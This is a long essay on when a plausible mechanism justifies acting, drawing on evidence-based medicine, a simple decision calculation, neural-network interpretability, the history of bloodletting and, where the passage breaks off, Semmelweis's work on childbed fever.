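# How far a plausible mechanism justifies action, in medicine and in neural networks

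## Mechanisms, outcomes and the decision to act

Mechanistic reasoning is inference from how a system works to how an intervention will affect an outcome that matters. A doctor reasons this way when she prescribes a drug because of its effect on a receptor, and an engineer does so when he alters part of a neural network because he thinks he knows what that part computes. In medicine, the record is mixed. Mechanistic reasoning led to ivacaftor, a drug that improved the lungs of a small group of people with cystic fibrosis in clinical trials. It also supported drotrecogin alfa, a sepsis treatment that left the market after later trials failed to show a benefit. Tonelli and Williamson (2020), in *Mechanisms in clinical practice*, discuss both drugs and say that the mechanism behind the sepsis drug had never persuaded many clinicians, because it relied on speculation about parts of the disease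 that few of them thought decisive.

Since the early 1990s, when the evidence-based medicine movement took shape, doctors and philosophers have argued about how much weight to give reasoning from mechanisms alongside clinical trials. People who study the internals of neural networks face a similar question when they propose to change or trust a model based on an explanation of how it works. In both fields, the question is whether a reason is good enough to act on, given the stakes and the alternatives.

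### What a mechanism is

Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, defined mechanisms as entities and activities organised to produce regular changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of their examples is the passage of a signal between two nerve cells. The first cell releases molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are the activities. Organisation matters because the cells must lie close enough for diffusion to work, and the steps must happen in the right order and at the right rate. A description is incomplete if someone draws an arrow from one stage to the next but cannot name the activity it represents.

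Glennan (1996), in *Mechanisms and the Nature of Causation*, had earlier defined a mechanism as a complex system whose parts interact according to direct causal laws, and held that two events are causally related when a mechanism connects them. Machamer and colleagues objected that biology seldom has such laws and that none describes, for example, how proteins bind to regions of DNA, although this binding is part of many mechanisms. Glennan and others later settled on a less demanding definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) describes as broadly accepted. It defines a mechanism as parts and activities organised to produce the behaviour to be explained. This definition requires neither laws nor regularity, so it covers mechanisms that work only some of the time.

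That last change matters for action because, if a mechanism can be chancy, someone may describe it correctly and still be unable to predict what it will do in the next patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes a model of how parts could produce a behaviour from a model of how they do produce it. Both can be equally clear and satisfying to read. The entry also warns of sketches, in which words such as "activate" or "inhibit" stand in for a process that nobody has yet found. "The drug inhibits inflammation" may be such a sketch, even though it sounds like a mechanism.

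### From a mechanism to a prediction

A mechanism is a thing in the world. Evidence for it is whatever gives us reason to believe that it exists and is as we describe it. An inference from it is a claim about what will happen if somebody intervenes. People easily confuse the three because a good description of a mechanism seems to imply what an intervention would do.

Ivacaftor illustrates the difference between having evidence for a mechanism and knowing that a treatment based on it works. The drug acts on a protein that forms a chloride channel on the surface of cells lining the airways. Some mutations leave the channel in place but too weak to keep the airways healthy, and laboratory measurements of the channel can provide evidence of this. The inference is that a drug that activates the channel will improve patients' lungs. That could have been false even if the biology was right because,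 as Tonelli and Williamson acknowledge, nobody fully understands how the loss of the channel leads to lung disease. Understanding a small part of the mechanism was enough to design the drug, but it took trials to show that it worked.

Howick (2011), a philosopher at Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, makes the same separation in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*. He argues that a description of a mechanism, even a true one, is not evidence that a treatment works. A chain or web of inference can count as evidence if it runs from the intervention, through every relevant mechanism, to an outcome patients care about, meaning that they feel better or live longer. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* adds that the chain has to start from evidence of the underlying mechanisms, not just a psychologically compelling story about them.

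The alternative to mechanistic evidence is outcome evidence, which philosophers call difference-making evidence. Researchers compare cases that received the intervention with cases that did not, and they don't need to know how the intervention works. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone identified how it relieves pain. Some philosophers, including Williamson, hold that a causal claim normally needs both kinds of evidence, but Howick disagrees.

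### Why the inference fails

Howick sets two requirements for relying on mechanistic reasoning. The first is that knowledge of the chain of mechanisms be "not incomplete", meaning that researchers have identified the mechanisms that link the intervention to the outcome and established how they behave when someone intervenes on them. This standard is modest. In the case he offers as a success, he looks for the absence of obvious gaps. The second is that the reasoning explicitly account for the fact that the mechanisms are complex and probabilistic. A single plausible pathway from drug to recovery does not meet this requirement, because other pathways in the body may have the opposite effect.

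These requirements exist because researchers often misidentify parts of a biological mechanism or miss them. Howick's example is metabolism, which every swallowed drug must pass through. He reproduces part of a chart that comes with 49 explanatory notes, some of which list unknowns, such as which of two reactions happens first. While such gaps remain, no one can be sure what effects a drug or its breakdown products will eventually have.

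The other failure occurs even when the parts are known, because they respond unexpectedly when something disturbs them. A drug can have opposite effects in different patients. Howick cites a list by Hauben and Aronson (2006) of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition for which doctors prescribe them. The list shows that the direction of an effect, as well as its size, can differ from what the mechanism would lead one to expect. It does not give rates, however, and a drug that makes one patient in a thousand worse may still be an excellent drug. A milder surprise came in the first trials of sildenafil, which found that it did little for its intended use but produced erections, and the manufacturer sold it as Viagra.

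Chance makes both problems worse. Scientists understand fairly well how smoking causes lung cancer, yet many smokers never develop the disease and some people who have never smoked do. When a treatment acts through several pathways whose effects also depend on chance, some helpful and some harmful, and the pathways influence one another, the net effect is very hard to compute from the effects of each pathway.

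Howick poses a dilemma for anyone who replies that these are all defects of knowledge that more biology would repair. Established accounts of what drugs do to the body have often been mistaken, so the defender must either treat the sound ones as exceptions, and concede that mechanistic reasoning is usually unreliable, or give up the idea that mechanisms yield stable and predictable causal laws. A defender could accept the first option. Howick thinks that some mechanistic reasoning is good enough to use without a trial, and if he is right, the practical task is to identify the exceptions beforehand. His two requirements are an attempt to do this, but they are demanding. Ivacaftor worked, though it would not have met the first requirement before its trials. An incomplete account of a mechanism can be a very good reason to run a test, even when it does not justify skipping one.

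### How evidence-based medicine ranks mechanisms

Evidence-based medicine asks doctors to base treatment on the best available evidence, and it ranks kinds of evidence for this purpose. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* quotes a well-known statement by Guyatt and others that the movement puts less emphasis on intuition, unsystematic experience and "pathophysiologic rationale" (a medical name for mechanistic reasoning) as sufficient grounds for a clinical decision. The word "sufficient" implies that mechanistic reasoning can still support a decision, even if it is not enough on its own.

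*The Oxford 2011 Levels of Evidence*, a widely used ranking from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, sorts evidence about treatments into five levels. Systematic reviews of randomised trials are at the top. Single randomised trials and observational studies with dramatic effects are second, non-randomised studies that follow comparison groups are third, and case series and comparisons with past patients are fourth. Mechanism-based reasoning is fifth and lowest. An assessor may move a study down for poor quality, imprecision or a very small effect, and up for a large one.

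*The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* traces rankings of this kind to a preference for methods less open to bias and confounding. Confounding is a difference between the compared groups, other than the intervention, that affects the outcome. If healthier people are more likely to take a certain pill, those who take it will live longer even if the pill does nothing. A randomised trial assigns the intervention by chance, which in a large trial tends to spread such differences evenly, including those nobody has thought of. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured differences.

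Mechanistic reasoning has a different weakness, since it involves no comparison. It ranks low partly because treatments that looked sound have turned out to do nothing or do harm. Howick concedes that this argument may be circular, because a trial that contradicts a mechanism shows the mechanism was misleading only if one already believes the trial. He therefore looks for independent grounds. Researchers have spent decades studying how comparative studies go wrong and how to fix them, but have given the pitfalls of mechanistic reasoning almost no comparable attention. This is a reason to trust trials more for now, though it would weaken if people began to check inferences from mechanisms as systematically as they check trials.

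Even supporters of the ranking differ on how low it should place mechanisms. In *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence*, Aronson (2016) calls it "a capital mistake" to justify a treatment by its mechanism before anyone has shown that the expected outcome occurs. He had taken a more permissive view six years earlier in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2010). He and his co-authors pointed out that good trials are sometimes unavailable, unfeasible, unethical or unnecessary, and concluded that a mechanistic chain should count as evidence that a treatment works if it has no gaps and allows for complexity. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless we read the later one as a rule for ordinary cases, in which the chain has gaps.

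Tonelli and Williamson object to the ranking because of how doctors treat individual patients. A trial of aspirin may show that most young patients in a selected group had milder tension headaches after taking it. To decide whether the result applies to an elderly patient with another kind of headache, doctors usually ask whether the difference matters to how the drug works. Tonelli and Williamson argue that because doctors must reason from mechanisms to apply a trial's result, placing one kind of evidence above the other misdescribes how doctors work. They do not claim that trials are dispensable. The objection is sound for applying results, but the ranking is still useful for its main purpose, which is to judge whether the treatment worked in anybody.

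### Acting on a chain that may be wrong

A ranking of evidence cannot by itself settle whether to act. Howick, Chalmers and colleagues (2011) state in *The 2011 Oxford CEBM Evidence Levels of Evidence (Introductory Document)* that the Oxford levels do not provide definitive recommendations. Weak evidence may be enough to act on when little can go wrong, while even fairly strong evidence may not be enough when the harm would be grave.

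Suppose the case for a drug has five links. The gut absorbs the drug; the drug reaches the right tissue; it binds to its target; the binding lowers blood pressure; and lower blood pressure means fewer deaths. Let each link be 90% likely to hold, and let the links be independent, so that the failure of one makes the failure of another neither more nor less likely. The probability that all five hold is

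0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59.

An argument in which every step looks safe therefore fails about two times in five. For the whole argument to be 90% likely to hold, each step would have to be about 98% likely.

The 59% figure is based on the simplifying assumption that the links fail independently. If a single error would break several links at once, the chain's probability of holding is higher, though never above the 90% of its weakest link. If the failures tend to occur in different circumstances, the probability is lower, with a minimum of 50%. A more serious limitation is that the calculation covers only one pathway. A second pathway that nobody has identified can cancel the benefit even if all five links hold. If the links end in a surrogate outcome, a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters, the step from the surrogate to that outcome still needs proof.

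Now let B be the benefit of acting if the account is right and H the harm if it is wrong, both in the same units and both compared with doing nothing. If p is the probability that the account is right, acting yields on average pB − (1 − p)H. Doing nothing yields zero. Acting is therefore better than not acting when

p > H / (B + H).

When harm and benefit are equal, the threshold for acting is 50%, and a chain that is 59% likely to hold meets it. When the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold rises to 80%, well above 59%. When the harm is a tenth of the benefit, the threshold is only 9%, which is why an uncertain mechanism can justify a precaution that would do little harm. A 59% chain justifies acting until the harm reaches about 1.4 times the benefit.

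The result depends on the estimate for each link. If the probability of each of the five links is 80% rather than 90%, the probability of the whole chain drops to 33%, which is too low to justify acting even when harm equals benefit. Such overestimates are easy to make. Howick remarks that apparent knowledge of some of a treatment's mechanisms gives it an "aura of acceptability", which leads doctors to use a harmful treatment more widely.

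Often one can test an account before deciding whether to act on it. Suppose a test would show for certain whether the account is right, at a cost C. Someone who runs the test and acts only if the account is right can expect a net benefit of pB − C. Testing is better than acting at once if C is less than (1 − p)H, the expected harm it prevents, and better than doing nothing if C is less than pB. With the 59% chain and equal benefit and harm, a test is worth running if C is less than about 0.41B, even though the chain alone was enough to favour action over inaction. If the harm is four times the benefit, the chain does not justify treatment, but it can justify a trial if C is less than about 0.59B.

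Urgency strengthens the case for acting without a test, because waiting uses up part of the benefit. At equal stakes, and if delay is the test's only drawback, testing first remains the better choice until the delay uses up almost 70% of the benefit. A patient who will die before the trial ends is past that point, while a healthy person who would take a preventive pill for the next thirty years is far from it. The number of decisions a test will inform also matters, since a trial that is expensive for one patient costs little per person when a million others stand to receive the treatment.

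Reversibility reduces the harm, H. If a doctor can stop a treatment after a quarter of the harm has occurred, a harm of 4B shrinks to B and the threshold falls from 80% to 50%. This holds only if she can detect the harm in time. She can see a rash in the patient who has it, but almost no single doctor could notice a rise in the death rate from five in a hundred to six, and stopping the treatment does nothing for those who have died. Real tests are also uncertain, and a test that follows the mechanism only as far as blood pressure covers four of its five links.

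### What it would mean to explain a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. The input may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a question. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result on. The weights are the network's stored parameters and normally stay the same from one input to the next. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with the input. An algorithm sets the weights during training. Engineers run the network on many examples, and the algorithm compares its outputs with the desired ones and repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Kästner and Crook stress in *Explaining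 AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that engineers therefore do not usually anticipate the specialised roles that components take on during training, even though they choose the layout, and that a network may have billions of parameters.

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to identify the parts of a network behind some behaviour, what each part computes, and how together they produce the output. Kästner and Crook recommend the methods of the life sciences, in which researchers divide a behaviour into sub-functions, assign each to a part of the system, and then alter that part to see what changes. A part may be a single unit or a pattern spread across many. Their example is CLIP, a model that learned to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers found that a paper label with the word "phone" could lead it to classify an apple as a phone. They then found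 units that respond to both images and written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict. Kästner and Crook want to know how a network is organised because no one can test it on every possible input, and this knowledge may help researchers predict its behaviour on untested ones. The inference is sound only if researchers have found the right parts and those parts work the same way on inputs unlike any that have been tested.

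## Bloodletting and the theory of the humours

Bloodletting is the removal of blood from a patient as a treatment, by cutting a vein or applying leeches. European doctors practised it for more than two thousand years. For much of that time they justified it by the theory of the humours, according to which health depends on a balance of fluids in the body.

### Four fluids in balance

The classic statement of the theory is in *On the Nature of Man*, a late fifth-century BC Greek treatise traditionally attributed to Hippocrates. Its author, possibly Hippocrates's son-in-law Polybos, wrote that the body contains four fluids, or humours, which are blood, phlegm, yellow bile and black bile. In this theory, people are healthiest when the humours are in due proportion and thoroughly mixed, and they feel pain when there is too much or too little of one, or when one separates from the rest. Each humour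 had two qualities and a matching season. Blood was hot and wet, like spring; yellow bile was hot and dry, like summer; black bile was cold and dry, like autumn; and phlegm was cold and wet, like winter.

Treatment followed from this. The doctor worked out from the symptoms which humour was at fault, then applied the same treatise's rule that emptying cures diseases of fullness and filling cures diseases of emptiness. If there was too much blood, he opened a vein. If there was too much bile or phlegm, he gave a drug that caused vomiting or diarrhoea. Diet was a slower way to the same end, since doctors believed that food and drink could both upset and correct the humours.

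The theory had some basis in observation. As Fukushima points out in *The Emergence of Black Bile in Humoral Theory*, Hippocratic authors inferred the fluids inside the body from what came out of it, such as the phlegm patients coughed up and the bile in vomit and faeces. But they disagreed about how many humours there were. The familiar list of four appears in only one Hippocratic treatise, *On the Nature of Man*. Another author counted blood, phlegm, bile and water, while a third traced all diseases to bile and phlegm alone. Nobody could measure the proportions of the fluids in a living patient, so doctors could not check whether a sick person had too much of one or whether treatment had corrected it. By Howick's standard, almost every step in the reasoning from treatment to recovery lacked support.

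The list of four humours owes its standing mainly to Galen, a Greek physician of the second century AD. *Hippocrates and the Humors*, a page on the website Explore Galen, explains that he believed *On the Nature of Man* contained Hippocrates' genuine teaching and wrote a commentary that spread its doctrine. According to the same website, he considered bleeding a good treatment for many serious illnesses that did not respond to diet, drugs, exercise, massage or purgatives. He also thought that surplus blood could turn into another humour, so a doctor might bleed a patient to prevent this corruption as well as to relieve excess. In Pergamon, Galen's home city, people were customarily bled every spring, the season that the theory linked with blood.

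Galen recommended bleeding only for some patients. In *Galen's Book on Treatment by Venesection* (translation, 1986), a late work, he told doctors to ask which states of the body require evacuation, which of those require bleeding, and which patients can bear it. A patient's age, the season, the country or a disorder of the stomach could rule out bleeding even when the disease required it. The doctor then had to choose a vein, and physicians had long disagreed about whether the choice mattered.

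### Why bleeding seemed to work

A doctor could use the theory to explain any illness, because each of the four fluids could be excessive, deficient or separated from the others, and age, season and climate could modify the diagnosis. Failures were just as easy to explain. If a patient died after a bleeding, a doctor could use Galen's conditions to argue that she had been too weak, that the season had been wrong, or that the wrong vein had been opened. The conditions were sensible as clinical caution, but nobody had said in advance what result would count against bleeding itself.

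Doctors reasoned similarly long afterwards, when inflammation had become the usual reason to bleed patients. In April 1836 an unnamed British reviewer of French medical works recalled, in *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, that British doctors had once believed a large bleeding could stop an inflammation at once. When it did not, they concluded that they had taken too little blood and bled the patient a second, third or fourth time.

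The treatment also gave the doctor something to do, and its effects were visible. The reviewer had watched patients fighting for breath lie back in comfort shortly after a full bleeding, and he thought this explained why doctors in all ages and countries had bled people with lung disease. The relief may well have been real, but it did not reliably show whether the disease was ending. Pierre-Charles-Alexandre Louis, one of the French authors under review, described a young man who entered a Paris hospital within a day of falling ill with pneumonia and lost 25 ounces of blood, about 0.7 litres. The next day his pain had eased and his pulse had slowed, and many of those present thought the disease was over. But when Louis examined his chest, he found that the pneumonia had spread. It kept spreading until the fifth day of the illness, and the patient began to recover only around the ninth or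 tenth.

The reviewer had seen something similar in soldiers with inflamed eyes. Army doctors bled them until they fainted, and the red surface of the eye turned pearly white. The redness returned when the circulation did. In both cases a surrogate outcome improved while the disease continued. Some of these patients would also have recovered without treatment, but a doctor who bled everyone could not have noticed this.

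### New theories for an old practice

By the early nineteenth century, many doctors who bled their patients were no longer trying to balance humours. Drakman (2024), in *The Open Body Closed*, studied 8,807 annual reports that Swedish provincial doctors wrote between 1820 and 1900. The Swedish word for "equilibrium" appears in none of them, and black bile comes up only four times. The word for "even", which the doctors often used to describe a healthy flow, appears 626 times. Drakman argues that they pictured the body as a system of moving fluids, a view the Dutch physician Herman Boerhaave had helped spread in the eighteenth century. They bled to clear blockages and get the blood moving. In 1845, one doctor found a very weak pulse in a farmer with an axe wound to the head, and opened a vein before he examined the injury.

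Other historians, including Charles Rosenberg and John Harley Warner, hold that doctors of this period still aimed at balance. Word counts alone cannot show whether they did, because doctors may not have mentioned a goal they thought obvious, and the surviving reports are unevenly spread over the century. Drakman concedes both points and bases her argument mainly on having read all the reports. Even if Sweden was unusual, her evidence shows that a trained profession could keep bleeding patients while relying little on the theory of the humours.

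In Paris, François-Joseph-Victor Broussais gave a different reason to bleed patients. He claimed that all fevers came from inflamed organs, so doctors should draw blood near the inflamed organ. For suspected pneumonia, doctors covered the patient's chest in leeches. As a measure of his influence, Alfredo Morabia's *The bloodletting controversy* (James Lind Library, 2004) reports that France imported 42 million leeches for medical use in 1833 alone.

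Hunt's *Abstract of the Proceedings of the Buffalo Medical Association* (1855) includes a paper by a Dr Burwell, an American with another theory in favour of bleeding. He thought that severe pneumonia involved an excess of fibrin, the substance that makes blood clot. The fibrin thickened the blood, slowed its passage through the lungs and supplied the material that clogged them, so it made sense to him to remove some by bleeding. He described a boy of five who became comfortable immediately after his second bleeding and was playing in the street a week later. A colleague had argued that uncomplicated pneumonia tends to get better by itself. Burwell rejected this for the severe type, but we would expect to see some recoveries like the boy's whichever of them was right.

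These doctors variously blamed disease on a surplus humour, a blocked flow, an inflamed organ and an excess of fibrin, but they all bled their patients with lancets or leeches. When a treatment survives so many changes of theory, its defenders are probably not deriving it from the theory. Their agreement was not independent confirmation either, because each new account started from a treatment that doctors already trusted. Refuting any one theory was therefore unlikely to end bloodletting.

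### Attempts to compare patients

Two centuries earlier, the Flemish physician and chemist Jan Baptist van Helmont had proposed a trial of bloodletting. He believed that disease disturbed a vital principle in the body and that bleeding weakened it further. Around 1643, according to *The ‘bloody Moloch’*, he challenged the followers of Galen to a contest. The two sides would cast lots to divide fever patients into two groups, one receiving the traditional treatment and the other no bleeding or purging. Only the outcomes would count, so nobody had to accept van Helmont's own mechanism. Some regard his plan as the first proposal to use chance in a clinical trial. No record shows that anyone took up the challenge.

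Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a British army surgeon, described roughly this kind of comparison in his 1816 Edinburgh thesis. He wrote that 366 sick soldiers were assigned in rotation to three surgeons. He and a colleague did not bleed their patients and lost six between them, while the third surgeon bled his and lost 35. If the account is accurate, about 2.5% of the soldiers died without bleeding and 29% died with it, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Strict rotation would also have made the groups fairly similar. But historians doubt that the trial took place as Lesassier Hamilton described it, so his figures are weak evidence about bleeding. His account does show that by 1816 someone understood what a fair test would look like.

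Louis's study is better documented. He doubted Broussais's theory and promoted what he called the numerical method, which meant recording cases in detail, grouping similar ones and counting their outcomes. He complained that doctors had grown used to regarding therapeutics as "a simple corollary of pathology", deriving treatments from theories of disease. He thought only observation and experiment could show whether a treatment worked.

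Louis studied bleeding in pneumonia by selecting 78 patients from his records at the Charité hospital in Paris, all of whom had been in perfect health before they fell ill. He compared 77 of them by when they were first bled. Of the 41 patients first bled on days 1 to 4 of the illness, 18 (44%) died, compared with nine of the 36 (25%) first bled on days 5 to 9. Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd", since everyone expected prompt treatment to save lives.

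Every patient in the comparison was bled, so Louis could learn whether early bleeding was better than late bleeding, but not whether bleeding was better than none. The groups also differed in ways that made early bleeding look worse. The early group had nearly twice as many patients over fifty, for whom pneumonia was especially dangerous, although the average ages were close (41 and 38). It also included people who might have died on day 5 whatever their doctors did, while anyone first bled on day 7 had already survived six days. Louis knew of both problems. He compared the severity of symptoms in the two groups and found no difference, but the late group still had the advantage of including only people who had lived long enough to join it.

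Morabia's re-analysis for the James Lind Library gives a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if the timing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about seven times in a hundred. He concludes that a protective effect of bleeding is highly unlikely. That seems too strong, because every patient in the study was bled and the known biases favoured the late group. The figures are still evidence against the belief that prompt bleeding shortens pneumonia and saves the patient.

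However, surviving patients who were bled early were ill for about 17 days on average, compared with 20 for those bled late. Louis took this as a modest benefit, but he could calculate the length of illness only for those who recovered. If early bleeding killed the weakest patients, the survivors would have been hardier and recovered sooner, so the treatment could have appeared to speed recovery while increasing deaths.

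Louis wrote that bleeding had a limited influence, but that doctors should not neglect it in severe inflammation of an important organ. He preferred the lancet to leeches, and later regretted that some readers thought he had rejected bleeding altogether. The reviewer in *An Essay on Clinical Instruction* pointed out that bleeding seemed to help only when the disease was near its natural end, so the improvement might be a coincidence. Nobody could tell, he argued, until a doctor was bold enough to treat pneumonia with "repose and water-gruel". He feared that doctors' feelings, which he called creditable, would prevent such a trial.

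Twenty years later, a German clinic did have patients who had lost no blood, and they died more often than those who were bled. Wunderlich, in *On Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1857), reported on 190 patients treated at Leipzig over five years, excluding those who were dying on arrival. Doctors had opened a vein in 47 of them, and three of these died (6.4%). Another 76 lost no blood during their illness, and 13 of these died (17.1%). A simple statistical test on the deaths alone gives a p-value of about 0.09, close to the 0.08 that the same test gives for Louis's patients. To someone who knew nothing else about the two studies, they would seem about equally good evidence for opposite conclusions.

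The most likely explanation is confounding. Since Galen, doctors had been taught not to bleed patients too weak to bear it, so the patients they did bleed were probably stronger. Suppose that 3% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones die, whether or not they are bled. If doctors bleed 41 robust patients and six frail ones, they can expect about three deaths. If they leave 36 robust and 40 frail patients alone, they can expect about 13. These totals match Wunderlich's figures, even though bleeding has no effect in the example. This does not prove that the Leipzig doctors chose patients this way, and bleeding may have helped or harmed the patients. But it shows that counting deaths was not enough to tell whether bleeding worked. Van Helmont's lots would have divided robust and frail patients between the groups regardless of what doctors thought they could endure.

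### The Edinburgh dispute

The most open argument about bleeding took place in the 1850s between two professors of medicine at the University of Edinburgh. John Hughes Bennett rejected the practice and William Pulteney Alison defended it. According to Drakman, nearly everyone who joined in took Alison's side.

Bennett began with a new theory of inflammation, which he set out again in *Treatment of Inflammation* (1864). Earlier doctors had located the essential change in the blood and its vessels, but Bennett placed it in the surrounding tissue, which he thought became irritated and drew fluid out of the vessels. Opening a vein could not reverse this. The body could clear the fluid only by forming cells from it and then absorbing them, which took strength that bleeding used up. Bennett thought that the strong pulse and fever, which doctors had treated as the disease, were signs that the body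 was repairing itself. The surgeon John Hunter had already called inflammation "a salutary operation" in a book published in 1794, as Cavaillon (2021) recounts in *Once upon a time, inflammation*.

Bennett used this theory to devise a treatment meant to support the patient. He gave mild salts during the fever, then beef tea and other nourishing food, and four to eight ounces of wine a day if the pulse grew weak. Over fourteen years at the Edinburgh infirmary, he treated 105 adults with pneumonia this way, and three died. Between 1839 and 1849, when doctors there still bled patients routinely, 222 of 648 pneumonia patients had died, about one in three. Bennett also cited a series of cases in which Joseph Dietl had let the disease run its course and lost one patient in thirteen.

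Bennett found the improvement from one death in three to one in 35 by comparing patients from different years. His own patients were under 32 on average. He left out a few who arrived at night already dying and some whom other physicians had partly treated. Diet and nursing had changed along with the bleeding, so even a real improvement might have had several causes.

Alison's side had another explanation, that diseases had changed in type. They believed inflammation had been vigorous in their fathers' day, when patients needed bleeding and could stand it, but was now weaker, and the same treatment did more harm. This allowed a doctor to bleed less without admitting that he and his teachers had been wrong. It was also hard to refute with Bennett's figures, because in any comparison between decades the disease may have changed in the meantime. Bennett dismissed the idea, along with changes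 in diet and drink, and credited the advance of medical science. To answer Alison properly, he would have needed to compare patients who were bled with patients who were not, in the same hospital and the same years, with treatment assigned by something other than a doctor's judgement.

Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, combined hospital reports from 1820 to 1859. Of the patients who were bled, 19.9% died, compared with 12.8% of those who were not. With so many patients, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference. But most of the patients who were not bled fell ill later, after bleeding had begun to decline, so Alison's objection also applies to these figures. The evidence from the period as a whole suggests that heavy bleeding made pneumonia more dangerous, but does not show by how much.

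Bennett was probably right to stop bloodletting, but his theory did a poor job of explaining why. It left out bacteria and the movement of white blood cells through vessel walls into inflamed tissue, which Julius Cohnheim demonstrated in 1867. Bennett nevertheless presented his results as the strongest proof of what "a more correct pathology" could do for treatment. He was still deriving treatments from pathology, the habit Louis had complained of, but he did count his patients afterwards.

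### Why doctors stopped

The timing makes it doubtful that Louis's and Bennett's statistics ended bloodletting. Broussais's theories had already lost support when Louis published his book in 1835, and Louis himself went on recommending bloodletting. Bennett lost the argument among his colleagues. Drakman searched the indexes of the two main Swedish medical journals of the nineteenth century and the papers of the Swedish medical society, and found no discussion of whether bleeding worked. Swedish doctors gave it up silently, including one who prescribed it in 1858 and sternly rebuked local people for using it in 1860.

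Historians have proposed other causes for the decline of bloodletting, including a growing faith in nature's power to heal, pressure from patients, and competition from homeopaths, whose remedies were gentle. Warner accepts that all of these contributed, but notes that each also led some doctors to defend bleeding more fiercely, as a mark of the regular profession. Drakman adds that alternative medicine had little influence in Sweden, where bleeding disappeared just as fast. The philosopher K. Codell Carter suggests that doctors had begun to treat poorer and weaker patients, who tolerated blood loss badly, but Swedish provincial doctors had treated the poor for centuries.

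Drakman's own explanation is that doctors came to imagine the body differently. In the early nineteenth century they saw it as open to its surroundings and dependent on steady flows in and out. From about the 1860s they came to see it as closed, with a limited store of energy that it must not waste. They had considered blood leaving the body a sign of healthy movement, but now they saw it as a loss. In the 1870s some doctors thought it wrong to take blood from healthy people for transfusions, and used lambs' blood instead. Her explanation fits the silence in the journals, since people seldom debate assumptions they do not notice. Drakman acknowledges that it leaves open why the assumptions changed, and offers it as one cause among several. Doctors may also have begun to talk about the danger of losing blood because they were already bleeding patients less.

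If she is even partly right, doctors gave up bloodletting more because their picture of the body changed than because of evidence about outcomes. The outcome was fortunate, but the process was unreliable, because a new picture could as easily have led them to adopt a harmful treatment as to drop one. Some support for bleeding also persisted. William Osler's textbook of medicine recommended moderate bleeding for some pneumonia patients in its first edition of 1892, and according to Brabin the advice remained until the sixteenth edition in 1947. The later justification was that removing blood lowered the pressure in the veins when pneumonia strained the heart.

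Brabin suggests a new mechanism by which bloodletting might have worked. Bacteria need iron, and two litres of blood contain almost 900 milligrams of it, about a quarter of what an average man has in his body. A moderate early bleeding might therefore have slowed an infection by limiting the bacteria's supply. He supports this with Louis's data, in which patients bled within two days recovered sooner, but the recovery times again come only from survivors. The hypothesis is coherent and might be true. On this evidence it would justify a laboratory experiment, but not bleeding a pneumonia patient.

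### Where bleeding still works

Doctors still remove blood to treat a few conditions. In hereditary haemochromatosis, the body absorbs too much iron and has no effective way to get rid of it, and the surplus damages the liver, heart and other organs. When a doctor removes blood, the bone marrow uses stored iron to make new red cells, so repeated sessions reduce the surplus. Doctors treat porphyria cutanea tarda, a disease that makes the skin blister in sunlight, in the same way, because iron in the liver helps to cause it. In polycythaemia vera, the marrow makes too many red cells, which thicken the blood and make dangerous clots more likely. Removing blood lowers the concentration of red cells.

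An ancient physician might recognise the reasoning, since each of these treatments removes an excess. But a laboratory can measure the iron or the red cells before and after every session, and the doctor stops when the level is low enough. Leeches can also help after a surgeon reattaches a finger, when the arteries may bring in blood faster than the damaged veins can carry it away, which can kill the tissue. The leeches draw off the surplus for a few days until new veins have grown.

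## Childbed fever and smoking: strong outcome data without a known mechanism

Doctors who bled their patients had plenty of explanations for the treatment but little sound evidence that it worked. In Vienna in the 1840s, by contrast, Ignaz Semmelweis had figures showing that fewer women died after childbirth when doctors washed their hands in a chlorine solution, but most of his colleagues did not believe his explanation. A century later, researchers linked smoking to lung cancer before anyone had worked out how smoke causes tumours. Philosophers have used both cases to argue about whether medicine can establish a cause without a known mechanism.

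### Two clinics in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that women contract around the time they give birth. The General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, and both originally trained doctors and midwives. In *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis Of Childbed Fever* (1861, reprinted in excerpts in 2008), Semmelweis recalled that an imperial decree in October 1840 sent all male students to one clinic to train as doctors and all female students to the other to train as midwives. Officially, pregnant women could not choose between the clinics, because they were assigned to one by the day they arrived.

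The doctors' clinic was far more dangerous. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated its mortality from Semmelweis's tables. Between July 1840 and October 1846, 2,117 of the 18,793 women admitted there died (11.3%). In the midwives' clinic, mortality stayed at around 3 to 4%, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. Women knew the reputation of the doctors' clinic, and the healthier ones were probably better able to time their arrival to avoid it, which would have exaggerated the gap. But when the fever was at its worst, the doctors' clinic moved sick patients to other wards and did not count their deaths, so its true mortality was higher than recorded.

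Semmelweis became an assistant in the doctors' clinic in 1846 and considered the usual explanations for the fever. If something in the air over Vienna caused it, it should have affected both clinics. He had women give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic, and asked the priest who visited the dying not to ring his bell. Neither change helped. In March 1847, his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed damage very similar to that in the women. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, who attended autopsies while student midwives did not, were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands to the women they examined.

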